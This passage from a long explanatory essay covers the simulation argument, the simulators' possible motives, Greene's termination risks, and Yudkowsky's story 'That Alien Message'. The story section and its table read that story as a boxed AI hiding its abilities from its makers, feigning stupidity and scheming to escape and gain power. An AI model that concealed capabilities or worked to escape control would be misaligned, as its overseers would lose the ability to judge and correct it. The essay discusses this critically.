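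Wolpert uses a theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice to show that many questions about simulation and self-simulation are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has the property. Simulating a particular universe is a property of this type. For any program P, one can build a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, simulates the universe. The new program simulates the universe only if P finishes, so an algorithm that could detect the simulation could also determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

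The theorem rules out only a method that can tell, for every program, whether it is a simulation. A programmer who has written a simulation may still know what it does. The theorem also has little direct bearing on a simulated physicist, because she doesn't have the program of her world to examine.

One of Wolpert's examples shows how little the inhabitants' experience might reveal about the machine. Cryptographers know how to run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. If simulators ran a universe this way, only someone with the key could read what was happening in it. The inhabitants' experience would be the same as without encryption, even if the simulators lost the key and could no longer observe them.

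### Which findings could change your mind

Bostrom imagines a window that opens in mid-air with a message saying that you live in a computer simulation and offering more information. If only one person saw it, hallucination would be a better explanation. If everybody saw it and cameras recorded it, the simulation hypothesis would be hard to reject. He also mentions that the simulators could provide evidence by bringing people into the level of reality where the simulation runs.

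A physical experiment that found evidence of a simulation could raise your credence in being simulated far more than a failed one would lower it. Suppose, for illustration, that your credence is one third, and you think that one set of simulators in a hundred would use a grid coarse enough to leave a cubic pattern in the cosmic rays. Suppose you also think that an unsimulated universe would have one chance in ten thousand of showing such a pattern from some unknown natural cause. If a thorough search finds no pattern, your credence falls only from 33.3 to 33.1 per cent, because few simulators would have left one to be found. If the search does find the pattern, your credence rises to 98 per cent. A successful search would change your credence little, however, if you thought that an unsimulated universe was about as likely as a simulated one to have a grid.

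Findings about how much computation or energy a simulation takes can lower credence in being simulated, but only if they concern what simulators would need to do. A proof that computing a single human mind took a star's worth of energy would weaken Bostrom's argument, because civilisations like ours could then run few ancestor-simulations or none. Birch's worry about trusting simulated physics would apply to that proof as well. Bostrom's argument would not be affected by a proof that no computer could simulate the Earth down to the scale of neutrinos, because simulators would not need that much detail. Evidence about humanity's chances of survival, as in Bostrom's example, can also change the credence without any search for the machine.

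In a perfect simulation, every possible observation would have the same probability as in an unsimulated world, so nothing the inhabitants observed could change their credence that they are simulated. Searching longer or building better telescopes wouldn't help. Wolpert makes the same point about physics in general, arguing that if the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, no experiment can rule out that everything we measure is the output of a program.

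Real simulators might not hide the machine perfectly, because hiding it takes effort and some of them might not mind if their subjects found it, or might want them to. The chance that simulated people will find traces of the machine therefore depends partly on the simulators' goals.

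## What they could infer about the simulators' purposes

Simulated people can't question their simulators, so they can only infer the simulators' goals by guessing what such beings would want or by examining the simulated world. The economist Robin Hanson read Bostrom's draft in 2001 and thought guesses about motive could support practical advice. Bostrom thought people should mostly go on studying the world as before.

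### Advice for a simulated party guest

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, starts from the ordinary rule that a decision should weigh every situation you might be in by its probability. If you might be simulated, you should therefore consider whether your actions would turn out differently in a simulation. To guess what kind of simulation it would be, he looks at the ones people already make. Some are for scholarship, but he suspects the vast majority will be for stories and games. For example, someone in the future might ask to play a famous film actor at a party at the turn of the millennium.

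A simulation of a party, run for a visitor from the future, might last one night and contain one building. If the visitor left to wander the city, the computer might erase the guests and simulate the people in the street instead. A guest who knew this would try to keep everyone amused and indoors. She would not save for retirement or send money to Ethiopia, since the simulation would end before she retired and would not include Ethiopia.

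Nobody could know their own situation in such detail, and Hanson claims only that the likely kinds of simulation, on average, give people reasons to behave in the same ways. He advises living more for today and caring less about distant strangers, since a very simple program may be producing their behaviour. He also advises being entertaining, taking part in important events, and keeping the famous people around you interested, in case one of them is a visitor from outside the simulation.

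The programmer Hal Finney counted 21 "if"s in Hanson's essay. In a message that Hanson quoted on a mailing list in March 2001, Finney complained that such speculations depend too much on what the simulators want. This is a serious problem because different motives call for opposite conduct. A simulator visiting a party wants drama, but a historian studying how ordinary people lived needs them to go on being ordinary. Simulators who reward good lives might want the generosity to strangers that a simulated party guest has reason to skip. Hanson mentions this last motive too, but nobody can work out the average he recommends without a probability for each motive.

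This objection weakens his advice to live for today less than it weakens the rest. If many simulations stop before the history they copy would have ended, then being simulated makes it more likely that your world will end soon, whether the simulators are historians or party-goers.

Bostrom argues that our best guide to how simulators set up our world is ordinary empirical study. If they made a world in which bread feeds people and neglected bridges fall down, we learn that by eating bread and inspecting bridges. He would revise most beliefs only slightly, because we have little reason to trust our understanding of posthuman minds. He thinks the simulation hypothesis would have many more testable consequences if we knew more about what posthumans want, perhaps by starting to become posthuman ourselves. Hanson could accept all of this and still say that a weak guess about motive is better than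 none. But a weak guess should have only a weak effect on how we act, and the advice to "be outrageous" calls for a large change.

### Simulators with simulators of their own

Bostrom argues that if we ever ran ancestor-simulations, we would have to suspect that our own simulators were simulated, and their simulators too. He compares simulators to gods because they made the world, can break its laws and can watch everything in it. But any simulators who were themselves simulated would be subject to the power of their own simulators.

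People who can't rule out being watched have to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps in an afterlife. Even people in base reality, who have no simulators but can't be sure of that, may therefore have a self-interested reason to behave ethically. Everyone else then has more reason to expect simulators who care about ethics, which strengthens their own motive. Bostrom thinks this might produce a moral rule that everybody had an interest in obeying, although no one had laid it down.

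The reasoning gives people at each level a motive to please their simulators, so it encourages whatever the simulators reward, which could be showmanship rather than kindness. Our own world offers little sign of simulators who intervene against cruelty. Bostrom mentions the possibility, which he calls farfetched, that simulators might skip the painful parts of people's lives and insert false memories of them, so that nobody ever suffers. He notes that you can entertain this idea only while you are not suffering.

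### Experiments that might end the world

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene (2018) considers the more drastic sanction of shutting the simulation down. He expects many simulators to be researchers asking what would have happened if history had gone differently, or what caused the First World War. To answer such questions, they would need to run a vast number of simulations with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends. If the people in one run discovered that they were simulated, their history might no longer follow a course that an unsimulated society could have taken, and the run's data about wars would be useless. Programmers today usually stop and restart a program that has gone wrong, because repairing it while it runs is harder and riskier. If a search for a grid in the cosmic rays succeeded, the simulators might therefore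 shut down our world.

Greene compares testing whether we are simulated to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette, where you learn only a little if you survive. He adds that physicists would have needed extreme rewards to justify running the Large Hadron Collider if it had carried even a 0.001 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose your credence in being simulated is one third, and one set of simulators in a hundred uses a grid coarse enough for us to detect. If one in a hundred of those would end the simulation once we found the grid, a thorough search has a 1 in 30,000 chance of ending the world, or about 0.003 per cent.

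The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) that a civilisation able to simulate universes has surely wondered whether it is simulated, so it would expect its simulated people to wonder too. Greene has an answer, because he treats philosophy and experiment differently. People in base reality also write papers about the simulation hypothesis, but they can't find a simulator's grid. They could still believe they had found one, because of a faulty instrument or a bad theory. Simulators who wanted to know how their own society would react to such news could find out by running a simulation in which the news was true.

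Simulators who disliked a discovery could also remove it. Greene objects that altering a simulation may spoil it for research. That is right if the alteration stops people from building computers or changes what they want. But if simulated people discovered a grid that base reality doesn't have, erasing their memory of it would bring the simulation closer to the history it is meant to copy. The simulators Bostrom describes could do this by rerunning a few seconds.

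Greene denies that his argument is a version of Pascal's wager, which recommends betting on God because the possible reward is infinite. The stakes in his argument are large but finite, so the technical objections to infinite rewards don't apply. But some simulators might be waiting to see whether a civilisation can find them, and might stop simulations whose inhabitants never try. The 1 in 30,000 figure covers only one way that an experiment could matter. Until someone has a reason to think that simulators who punish discovery outnumber those who reward it, the risk gives physicists no clear reason to stop looking.

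Greene's other warning is about building simulations. He imagines Margaret, a computer scientist who writes a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent nested simulations, the program ends any run in which the simulated Margaret starts the program herself. When Margaret finishes it, she wonders whether to run it. Greene scores running it as 1 if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it as 0.

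All the Margarets have the same reasons, so they will probably make the same choice. If the original Margaret runs a million simulations, and nearly all the simulated Margarets finish the program too, a Margaret who presses the button has only about one chance in a million of being the original, and her expected score is almost −1. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what you should expect given that you do it, recommends leaving the program alone. It is harder to get a verdict from causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. The more certain Margaret is that she will press the button, the more likely it is that pressing it would kill her, and the more certain she is that she won't, the safer it looks. Greene concludes that she should refrain. If she refrains for reasons that would also persuade the original, she can infer that the original refrained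 too, so nobody has run the program and she is the original.

If whole civilisations reason like Margaret, they are more likely to abstain from running simulations. But as with Harris's similar argument, nearly all of them would have to be cautious to keep the number of simulations low. The odds of a million to one also assume that nearly all the simulated Margarets finish the program, and in practice simulated people might seldom get that far. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thomas's work on the subject notes that most simulations probably contain no simulations of their own, so discovering that a laboratory is running billions of simulations could make it *less* likely that you are simulated.

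### Take-off as a clue

All these arguments start from a guess about the simulators' purpose. A bolder idea is that we can infer the purpose from our place in history. If AI take-off is the most important event in a civilisation's existence, simulators may want to study how it happens, and people living shortly before it have a reason to suspect they are part of the study.

This idea is nearly as old as Bostrom's argument. In March 2001, Hanson also quoted a message from Robert Bradbury, whose figure for a planet-sized computer Bostrom used. Bradbury suggested that the simulators might want to see how many ways civilisations can "crash and burn when the singularity hits". "Singularity" is a common name for the take-off.

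Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave a fuller version at the 2012 Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI. In his account, superintelligences want to communicate with one another, so they simulate one another's origins as efficiently as they can. To learn what kind of mind might emerge elsewhere, a superintelligence would concentrate on the period when people build superintelligent machines rather than on thousands of years of farming. Most simulated people would therefore live in that period.

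Tallinn's version may put us too close to take-off. If the simulators split each run into many as take-off approaches, to see how late decisions affect the result, the number of simulated people would multiply until the last moment, and a typical one would be seconds away from take-off. But people have been discussing take-off for decades. The simulators may not split their runs this way, but then we need a further assumption about their methods.

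James Miller and Alexey Turchin (2025) argue in *Our Reality* that our universe is probably a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of an AI that devotes all the resources it can get to a goal worthless to anyone else, whether or not that goal involves paperclips. As such an AI spreads through space, it may meet others, and it needs to know how much of its resources to put into defence and what it could trade. Evolution might produce far fewer kinds of mind than there are kinds of AI that someone might build, so the AI simulates evolved species, sees which AIs they create, and estimates how common each kind of AI is.

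The argument has four steps. Humanity is likely to build such an AI. Humans are a fairly typical intelligent species, so other species often build one too. These AIs devote large resources to learning about their rivals. We are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most people like us. Even if each step has a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 24 per cent.

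Miller and Turchin also list facts that their hypothesis would explain, including how close we are to take-off, the absence of aliens, and their readers' unusual interest in AI. That interest can be explained without a simulator, because people who enjoy strange questions about their own existence are the ones who read forum posts about them, and many of these people go to work on AI. For other items, almost any observation would count in favour of the hypothesis. Miller and Turchin cite both the complexity of nature, because the simulation has to be accurate, and the simplicity of physical law, because it saves computation, though they admit that the second point counts against the first.

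The hypothesis predicts that the simulation will end or restart once humans lose control to an AI or make sure never to build one. Nobody inside the simulation could record this happening. But if humans permanently gave up building superintelligent AI and the world carried on, that would count against the hypothesis.

Miller and Turchin acknowledge that they might be wrong, because the AI might estimate its rivals without simulating anyone, or its simulations might be too crude to contain conscious people. A commenter under their post pointed out that engineers who simulate cars and aircraft don't model every molecule, and that simpler models of civilisation might be good enough to predict what AI it would build. Another noted that an AI with good values would also want to know who it might meet. So even if take-off were a clue that we are simulated, it wouldn't show that the simulator was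 hostile or that we were going to lose.

Miller and Turchin say that simulating a superintelligence could be dangerous, so it is safer to simulate the people who build it and infer the rest. But a simulator that does this cannot directly observe the finished AI's values, even if those values are what it wants to learn about.

### Cheap things that nobody does

One objection applies to every purpose discussed so far. In *Are we so good to simulate?*, Katja Grace (2024), who studies the future of AI, points out that simulating human history might take a tiny share of a future civilisation's resources, but so would an astronomical number of other things. Because its resources are finite, the civilisation can do only a few of them. The fact that something would take few resources is therefore a poor reason to expect it to happen.

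This is a good reply to the claim that with so much computing power, somebody is bound to simulate us. It is weaker against a simulator with a pressing reason, which Miller and Turchin intend theirs to be. One of their readers had always found the simulation argument implausible because he saw no motive for it, and he changed his mind when he saw theirs. A commenter on Grace's post also replied that a few runs would be enough. As far as we know, there is only one original human history, so with 99 simulated copies, 99 per cent of people like us would be simulated.

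Grace also argues that a mind takes about the same resources whether or not it is mistaken about where it is. She sees no reason for a civilisation to run many more deceived minds than minds that know their situation. She guesses that among people who believe they are in a certain place, those who are right outnumber those who are mistaken by at least a thousand to one.

A commenter answered with invented figures. In the example, a trillion humans live before simulations become easy to run, and their descendants create a million trillion minds, of which only one in ten thousand is deceived. If those 100 trillion deceived minds all believe that they live before the age of simulations, 99 per cent of people who believe this are wrong, even though very few minds are deceived. The proportion who are wrong depends on how many deceived minds there are for each person who really lived in the earlier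 period, and Grace's ratio doesn't settle that.

The comments under Grace's post also show that other purposes are easy to think of. One participant suggested that a civilisation that was bad at philosophy might simulate others and take their answers. He would pick species that spent a long time reflecting, and would stop the run before they built AI, so that no AI could deliberately give him a false answer. On this theory, being close to take-off would mean that our run had nearly served its purpose or had failed. Another commenter replied that our timeline looks dangerous to choose, since it may soon contain an AI able to outwit careless simulators.

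### How much the clue is worth

Suppose a civilisation has 100 billion people in its whole history, 8 billion of them in the generation that lives through take-off. Simulators run 10 full histories and 100 simulations of that generation alone.

The 10 full histories contain 100 billion simulated people each, or 1,000 billion in total. The 100 short runs contain 8 billion each, or 800 billion in total. Adding the 100 billion people who lived originally gives 1,900 billion people, of whom 1,800 billion, or 94.7 per cent, are simulated.

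The take-off generation includes 8 billion originals, 80 billion simulated people from the full histories and 800 billion from the short runs, so 880/888 of its members, or 99.1 per cent, are simulated. The other 92 billion originals are simulated only in the full histories, so the simulated share of their generations is 920/1,012, or 90.9 per cent. By the indifference principle, someone who doesn't know when they live should be 94.7 per cent confident that they are simulated, and 99.1 per cent confident if they learn that they belong to the take-off generation.

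All of this follows from the choice of 10 and 100, for which nobody has any evidence. Other choices give other results:

| What the simulators run | Simulated share of all people | Of the take-off generation | Of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 full histories and 100 runs of the take-off generation | 94.7% | 99.1% | 90.9% |
| 10 full histories only | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 full histories and 100 runs of 8 billion earlier people | 94.7% | 90.9% | 94.9% |
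| 10 histories that stop before the take-off generation | 90.2% | 0% | 90.9% |
| 1 run of the take-off generation and nothing else | 7.4% | 50% | 0% |

If the simulators run only full histories, living near take-off is no evidence of whether you are simulated. If they prefer an earlier age, it is slight evidence that you are not, and if they always stop before take-off, it is proof that you are not. Anyone who treats living near take-off as a sign of being simulated is assuming that simulators are especially interested in take-off.

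Bostrom applies similar arithmetic to simulations of a single person, which he calls "me-simulations." A full history contains about 100 billion people, so most simulated people would be in me-simulations only if these outnumbered full histories by about 100 billion to one. Runs of the take-off generation would have to outnumber full histories by just 12.5 to one, so it is much more plausible that most simulated people are in those. But the number of full histories is unknown, so the number of take-off runs needed is also unknown.

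The figures in the table also assume that somebody runs simulations. Suppose you think it equally likely that the simulators in the first row exist and that nobody simulates anyone. Before considering when you live, your credence in being simulated is half of 94.7 per cent, or 47.4 per cent. How that credence should change when you learn that you live near take-off depends on the theoretical dispute described earlier. Bostrom would compare you only with others in the take-off generation and keep the even odds that the simulators exist, which gives half of 99.1 per cent, or 49.5 per cent, an increase of about two percentage points.

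You could instead treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who ever lives, as the Doomsday argument does. The take-off generation makes up only 8 per cent of people without simulations, but 46.7 per cent with them (888 billion out of 1,900 billion). You are therefore nearly six times as likely to find yourself in that generation if the simulations exist, and by Bayes' rule your credence in being simulated rises to about 85 per cent. People who find take-off a striking clue are usually reasoning this way. Bostrom objects to this reasoning, as he does to the Doomsday argument.

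### What an AI take-over would do to the three propositions

We could be simulated even if AI is going to destroy humanity and nearly all other civilisations also fail too early to run simulations themselves. An AI that destroyed its makers could still convert planets into computers and run simulations of those makers. It might do so to learn about its own origins, or for the reason that Miller and Turchin give.

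Bostrom's formula counts only the ancestor-simulations that posthuman civilisations run, so the result depends on whether an AI that has killed its makers counts as part of such a civilisation. If the AI continues the civilisation that built it, that civilisation has become posthuman without any humans, and early failure (the claim that almost all civilisations die out before the posthuman stage) is false. If only human survivors count, early failure is true, but most people could still be simulated, because the formula leaves out the simulations that AIs run. Suppose that 99 civilisations in 100 build an AI that kills them, and that one such AI in a thousand runs a million ancestor-simulations. There are then 0.99 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 990 simulated people for every unsimulated one, so 99.9 per cent of people are simulated.

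Human extinction by AI does not by itself establish Bostrom's first proposition in the sense his argument needs. A nuclear war or a pandemic that left no successor would support it much better. If most civilisations end by building an AI that replaces them, the question becomes what those AIs want, and the second proposition has to cover them too. Perhaps almost none of them would run ancestor-simulations.

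Take-off also matters because a civilisation that fills its solar system with computers may take too much computing power to keep simulating. Bostrom remarks that, if so, we should expect our simulators to stop the run when we are about to become posthuman. Hanson had joked that anyone who wants rich descendants should hope to be simulated, since the third proposition makes the first less likely. Bostrom replied on the mailing list in March 2001 that simulators would probably often stop runs that had come to need a lot of computing power. The best outcome would therefore be the second proposition, in which civilisations survive and hardly any of them run ancestor-simulations.

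### Acting on a guess

None of this matters for most decisions. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had posted an idea much like Miller and Turchin's, but he replied under their post that he didn't take it very seriously. He distrusts this kind of reasoning about one's own place among observers. He thinks a simulation of take-off would be most useful if it followed the physics of base reality, so the best way to behave would be the same in both. Even if simulators are watching to see what AI we build, people who want it to be safe should still try to make it safe.

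Turchin disagreed in the same discussion. He thought that people who knew they were simulated should care mainly about what their simulators would conclude, and that even a small chance of escaping or negotiating might be worth more than anything else they could do. But he also wrote that he didn't know what people in an alien simulation should want. It is hard to see how they could negotiate without knowing that.

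The strongest case for changing how we act concerns the far future. Some people who want to do as much good as possible focus on humanity's long-term survival, because the future could contain vastly more people than are alive now. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argued in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) that the possibility of simulations narrows the gap in value between this work and helping people now. If many copies of us live in short simulations, those copies have no far future to protect, but they still do real good when they relieve someone's suffering today.

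Suppose you can either save one life now or make a contribution to the far future. The contribution is worth a million lives if you are in an original history and nothing if you are in a short simulation. You think there is a 10 per cent chance that a billion short simulations of our time exist, and a 90 per cent chance that none do. If you consider only what you yourself bring about, you should choose the contribution, because you are probably not simulated and its expected value is about 900,000 lives against one.

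Tomasik instead adds up the effects of all your copies' choices. They think as you do, so they will choose as you choose, like Greene's Margarets. If you all save a life, there is a 10 per cent chance that you save a billion lives between you, an average of 100 million. If you all work for the far future, only the original's work succeeds, and it is worth a million lives. Helping now is therefore a hundred times better, even though you still think it unlikely that anyone is simulating you.

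The result depends on the figure of a billion simulations, which is as much a guess as the 10 and 100 in the table. With a million instead, saving lives now would be worth about 100,000 lives on average, and work on the far future would again be worth more. Assuming a larger future is not enough to favour work on it, since a larger future could also run more simulations of us. Tomasik's rough calculation still favoured work on the far future, though by much less than the future's size alone would suggest.

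## The story of the alien message

People who can only guess at their simulators' motives would learn much more if the simulators sent them something to study. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity receives such a message. The story is about how much a mind could work out from very little data, and humanity represents an AI in a box.

### Four million bits

The story takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness. Every 1,005 milliseconds, a single star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The stars lie at different distances, yet the light from the changes reaches the Earth at regular intervals. The intervals are less regular when observed from telescopes in high orbit, so the display seems to be aimed at the Earth.

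Most people interpret bright and dim as the ones and zeros of a message. A few careful thinkers object that this assumes too much about the cause, since anyone who could alter stars could have signalled with a big flashlight. The data are structured. If you cut the sequence into groups of 32 bits, each group resembles the one before it, and only 7 bits differ between the first group and the second. After about five hours, at bit 16,385, the sequence starts to roughly repeat itself, which suggests rows of 512 groups. The flickering stops after 256 rows, for a total of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which take about 49 days to arrive.

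The grid looks like a picture in which each group gives the colour of one point. But neighbours in a row are more alike than neighbours in a column, which you wouldn't expect of a scene projected onto a symmetrical grid. Physicists invent universes that could have produced it, and after some years two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a space with three dimensions of one sort and two of another. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change by fixed rules, like the Game of Life.

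Occasionally, researchers show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the data, and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit any data its inventors have already seen, so predicting unseen rows is a much better test. The students reinvent both leading theories but never beat them.

Ten years later, a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton should have produced. A group of physicists who have isolated themselves with its first 32 rows write elegant equations of motion, which then predict the remaining rows well. The third grid comes after another ten years and forces a major revision, because it takes three frames to show acceleration. If an object is at positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ in frames separated by a time Δt, its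 acceleration is roughly:

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Over the following millennia, people realize that some of the objects have tentacles and are using them to teach humanity to say "rock". Having long since worked out much of the senders' physics, people conclude that the senders have badly underestimated them and are probably not very bright. They also infer that physics in the senders' universe allows immensely powerful computers, and that our universe is a simulation running on one. They decide not to search the simulation for bugs because they might shut themselves down, the same danger Greene sees in looking for a simulator's grid. They pretend to be stupid while they plan how to persuade the senders to let them out, and they gain power over the senders' world before the senders suspect anything.

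### The makers as the aliens

Almost everything in the story has a counterpart in the situation of a boxed AI.

| In the story | For a boxed AI |
|---|---|
| Humanity, with its many Einsteins | An AI that reasons better than its makers |
| The flickering stars | The AI's only input, such as a camera or a stream of text |
| One grid | One frame from the camera |
| Ten years between grids | The time the AI has to think between inputs |
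| The five-dimensional world | Our physical world |
| Creatures teaching the word "rock" | Makers giving the AI simple lessons and tests |
| Theories about how the senders evolved | The AI's understanding of human psychology |
| Pretending to be stupid | Hiding abilities from the makers |

In the story, the hardware melts whenever anyone tries to build a powerful AI. This detail has no counterpart, and Yudkowsky admits that he needs it only to keep human beings in the plot.

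Readers who would dismiss an AI's deductions as magic may find it believable that a planet of physicists could make them. The story is less persuasive about motive. Its humans want to escape because creatures with great power and little sense control their world, and most readers would sympathise. Whether an AI would want to escape depends on its goals, which its skill at physics does not determine.

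The humans also start with advantages that some AIs would lack: mathematics, a scientific tradition and a world of their own in which to experiment. An AI that had seen only the view from a webcam would have to invent all its mathematics. An AI trained on human writing is at the opposite extreme, since it doesn't have to deduce human psychology from our gestures.

### How much one bit can tell you

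Yudkowsky draws the moral that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. People sometimes answer that there must be a limit to what anyone can deduce from finite evidence. He agrees, but he thinks they place the limit near human ability only because that is the scale they are used to.

The limit for a single bit is easy to derive. Suppose that each of your hypotheses predicts the next bit with certainty, and that the ones predicting a 1 have a total probability of p. If the bit is 1, you can discard all the others, which have a probability of 1 − p. If it is 0, you discard p. Before you look, the amount you should expect to discard is:

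p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

On average, a bit removes the most probability when it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it then removes half. A surprising bit can remove much more. If the probability of a 1 is 0.01 and the bit turns out to be 1, you discard 99 per cent of the probability. But you would expect that only one time in a hundred, and the average removed by a bit with these odds is about 2 per cent.

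At the maximum rate, 20 bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of about a million equally likely ones, and each further bit doubles that number. Four million bits could in principle pick one out of 2 to the power of four million, far more hypotheses than anyone could ever list.

Redundancy lowers the limit, because a bit you could have predicted gives you little information. In the story, 7 of the first 32 bits change from one group to the next. If every bit had that chance of changing, and the data had no other pattern, a perfect code could store each group in about 24 bits instead of 32, and the whole grid would hold at most 3.2 million bits of information. Any further pattern would reduce this again. The information can also be irrelevant to what you want to know, since a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds you consider possible.

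Solomonoff induction describes a reasoner that reaches the limit. It considers every program that a universal computer could run and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program counts 1,024 times as much as a rival that is 10 bits longer. As data arrive, it discards every program whose output doesn't begin with those data, and it uses the rest to predict what comes next. If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x, and x1 is that string followed by a 1, then:

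Probability that the next bit is 1 = M(x1) / M(x)

(Strictly, the weights need rescaling, because some programs stop producing output.) Among programs that fit the data equally well, only length matters.

No computer can carry this out, because that would require determining which programs will ever produce the required output, and no algorithm can do that in every case. The result also depends on the programming language. A law that takes 100 bits in one language might take 300 in another, and although enough data will outweigh the difference, three frames of video may not. Yudkowsky also raises the ethical worry that the procedure would simulate every sentient being that a computer can simulate, and he is glad that it is only a formalism.

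Human scientists certainly fall short of this ideal, as any physical reasoner must. That leaves a great deal of room to improve on human reasoning, but we can't infer from it how much a machine could improve. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to using its data efficiently.

### The third frame of a falling apple

His boldest example is a superintelligence that watches the world through a webcam. He writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

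Three frames do reveal the acceleration. If they are a tenth of a second apart and the apple starts from rest, it will have fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres, and the formula above gives 980 centimetres per second squared, the usual figure for gravity at the Earth's surface. But Newton's theory predicts this as well as general relativity does. In general relativity, a clock at height h runs faster than one on the ground by the fraction gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. For a height of one metre, this is about one part in 10¹⁶. During the apple's fall, the two clocks would drift apart by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds, while a typical webcam takes a frame every thirtieth of a second. Nothing the camera records could favour Einstein over Newton, so the superintelligence's only reason to take general relativity seriously would be that the theory is simple.

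The best-known criticism of the example is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. It argues that the frames don't even support Newton's law of gravity. Under that law all masses attract each other, but a video of two apples shows them falling side by side without drawing together. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, would each move about 1.3 billionths of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (The post's figure is about ten times smaller because of an error in converting the force to an acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between metal balls in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, which nobody would set up by accident.

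Other explanations of the fall look simpler to someone who has seen only the video. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI has to suppose that an unseen object exists that is some 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. It also can't check that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because the apple's distance from the centre of the Earth hardly changes. More video wouldn't help much, because the AI could predict almost everything in the two-thousandth frame of falling apples from the earlier ones.

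These are strong objections to the idea that the AI could *conclude* anything about gravity between masses. But the spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein was led to general relativity partly by the thought that someone in a closed, accelerating cabin would see objects fall just as they do on Earth. Newton's theory doesn't explain why heavy and light things fall at the same rate, whereas Einstein's makes this a basic principle. An AI that noticed several objects of different sizes falling at the same rate, and considered the spaceship, would have one of Einstein's clues.

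Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never said the AI would conclude that general relativity was true. In the story, he writes that the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps less favoured than Newtonian mechanics. titotal acknowledges that the passage might mean only that the AI would invent the equations, but answers that a monkey at a typewriter could do that. He argues that what matters is whether the AI learns something it can use.

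The next dispute is about how simple general relativity is. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the critique also appeared, pointed out that Einstein's central equation is short and we may find the theory complicated only because we learn flat geometry first. A mind that had spent many lifetimes exploring curved geometries might find it as natural as Newton's. The answer was that the short equation depends on a great deal of unstated mathematics, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use a constant downward acceleration and ignore both theories. The commenter objected that this confuses a theory that is quick to compute with one that is short to state, which is the only kind Solomonoff induction favors.

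Suppose that general relativity takes 50 bits more to state than Newton's theory. It starts with about a thousand-trillionth of the weight of Newton's theory, and webcam footage will never change that ratio. A mind that tracks a quintillion theories might get to general relativity, but one that tracks only a dozen never would. So the weaker reading of the claim could well be true, but it gives the AI little to act on, because the theory would be one entry in an enormous list.

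Some defenders think the apple itself is evidence, because a world with only Newton's mechanics has no chemistry and so can't grow apples. An AI that compared whole universes would favour those whose laws allow apples. This is a good reason to expect the AI to think about atoms, but a weaker reason to expect it to think about curved space. titotal's post also asks readers to ponder pictures of an apple and some grass, but both turn out to be computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that might be in a simulation has to allow for such pictures, and its simulators would have no reason to program general relativity into a scene with one apple.

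Solomonoff induction might still favour real physics, because the shortest program that outputs the picture could be one that simulates our universe and then points to an artist's computer inside it. That program would contain the true laws of physics, even though the apple in the picture obeys none of them. But the pointer has to specify a planet, a date and a file, which may take far more bits than the laws themselves. It is hard to say which kind of program would be shortest, and it seems unlikely that a real machine could find it.

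None of this weakens the story much, because in it humanity has a series of enormously detailed frames, millennia of further data and senders who are trying to teach. But it is a reason not to assume that a clever enough AI could work out anything from any scrap of evidence.

### Decoding a file from a stranger

The story's first step, finding that the message forms a grid, is close to something mathematicians can already do. In 1974, the Arecibo radio telescope beamed a string of 1,679 bits into space. Arranged in a grid, the bits form a picture that includes a person, the DNA double helix and the solar system. Science News' *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* describes a method for finding the number and size of such a string's dimensions by searching for order in the bits.

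The later steps are harder to test. In June 2022, a member of LessWrong posted a file of 2,095 numbers, with a cover story about a puzzling email from a friend at NASA, and gave the forum two weeks to explain where the numbers came from. People could work together, and would succeed if they found a short program that produced the file or described precisely enough how it was generated.

The hidden program starts with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and moves along it, appending new numbers to the end. At each step it looks at the next two numbers. If both are between −2 and 2, it appends three numbers (their product plus one, the first minus the second, and the second minus the first) and moves on two places. Otherwise it appends half of the first number and moves on one place. Because 2.1 is greater than 2, the first two steps append 0.65 (half of 1.3) and 1.05 (half of 2.1). The third step takes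 −0.5 and 0.65, and appends 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. As the list grows, new numbers land further from the ones that produced them, and the organiser expected this to make the puzzle difficult.

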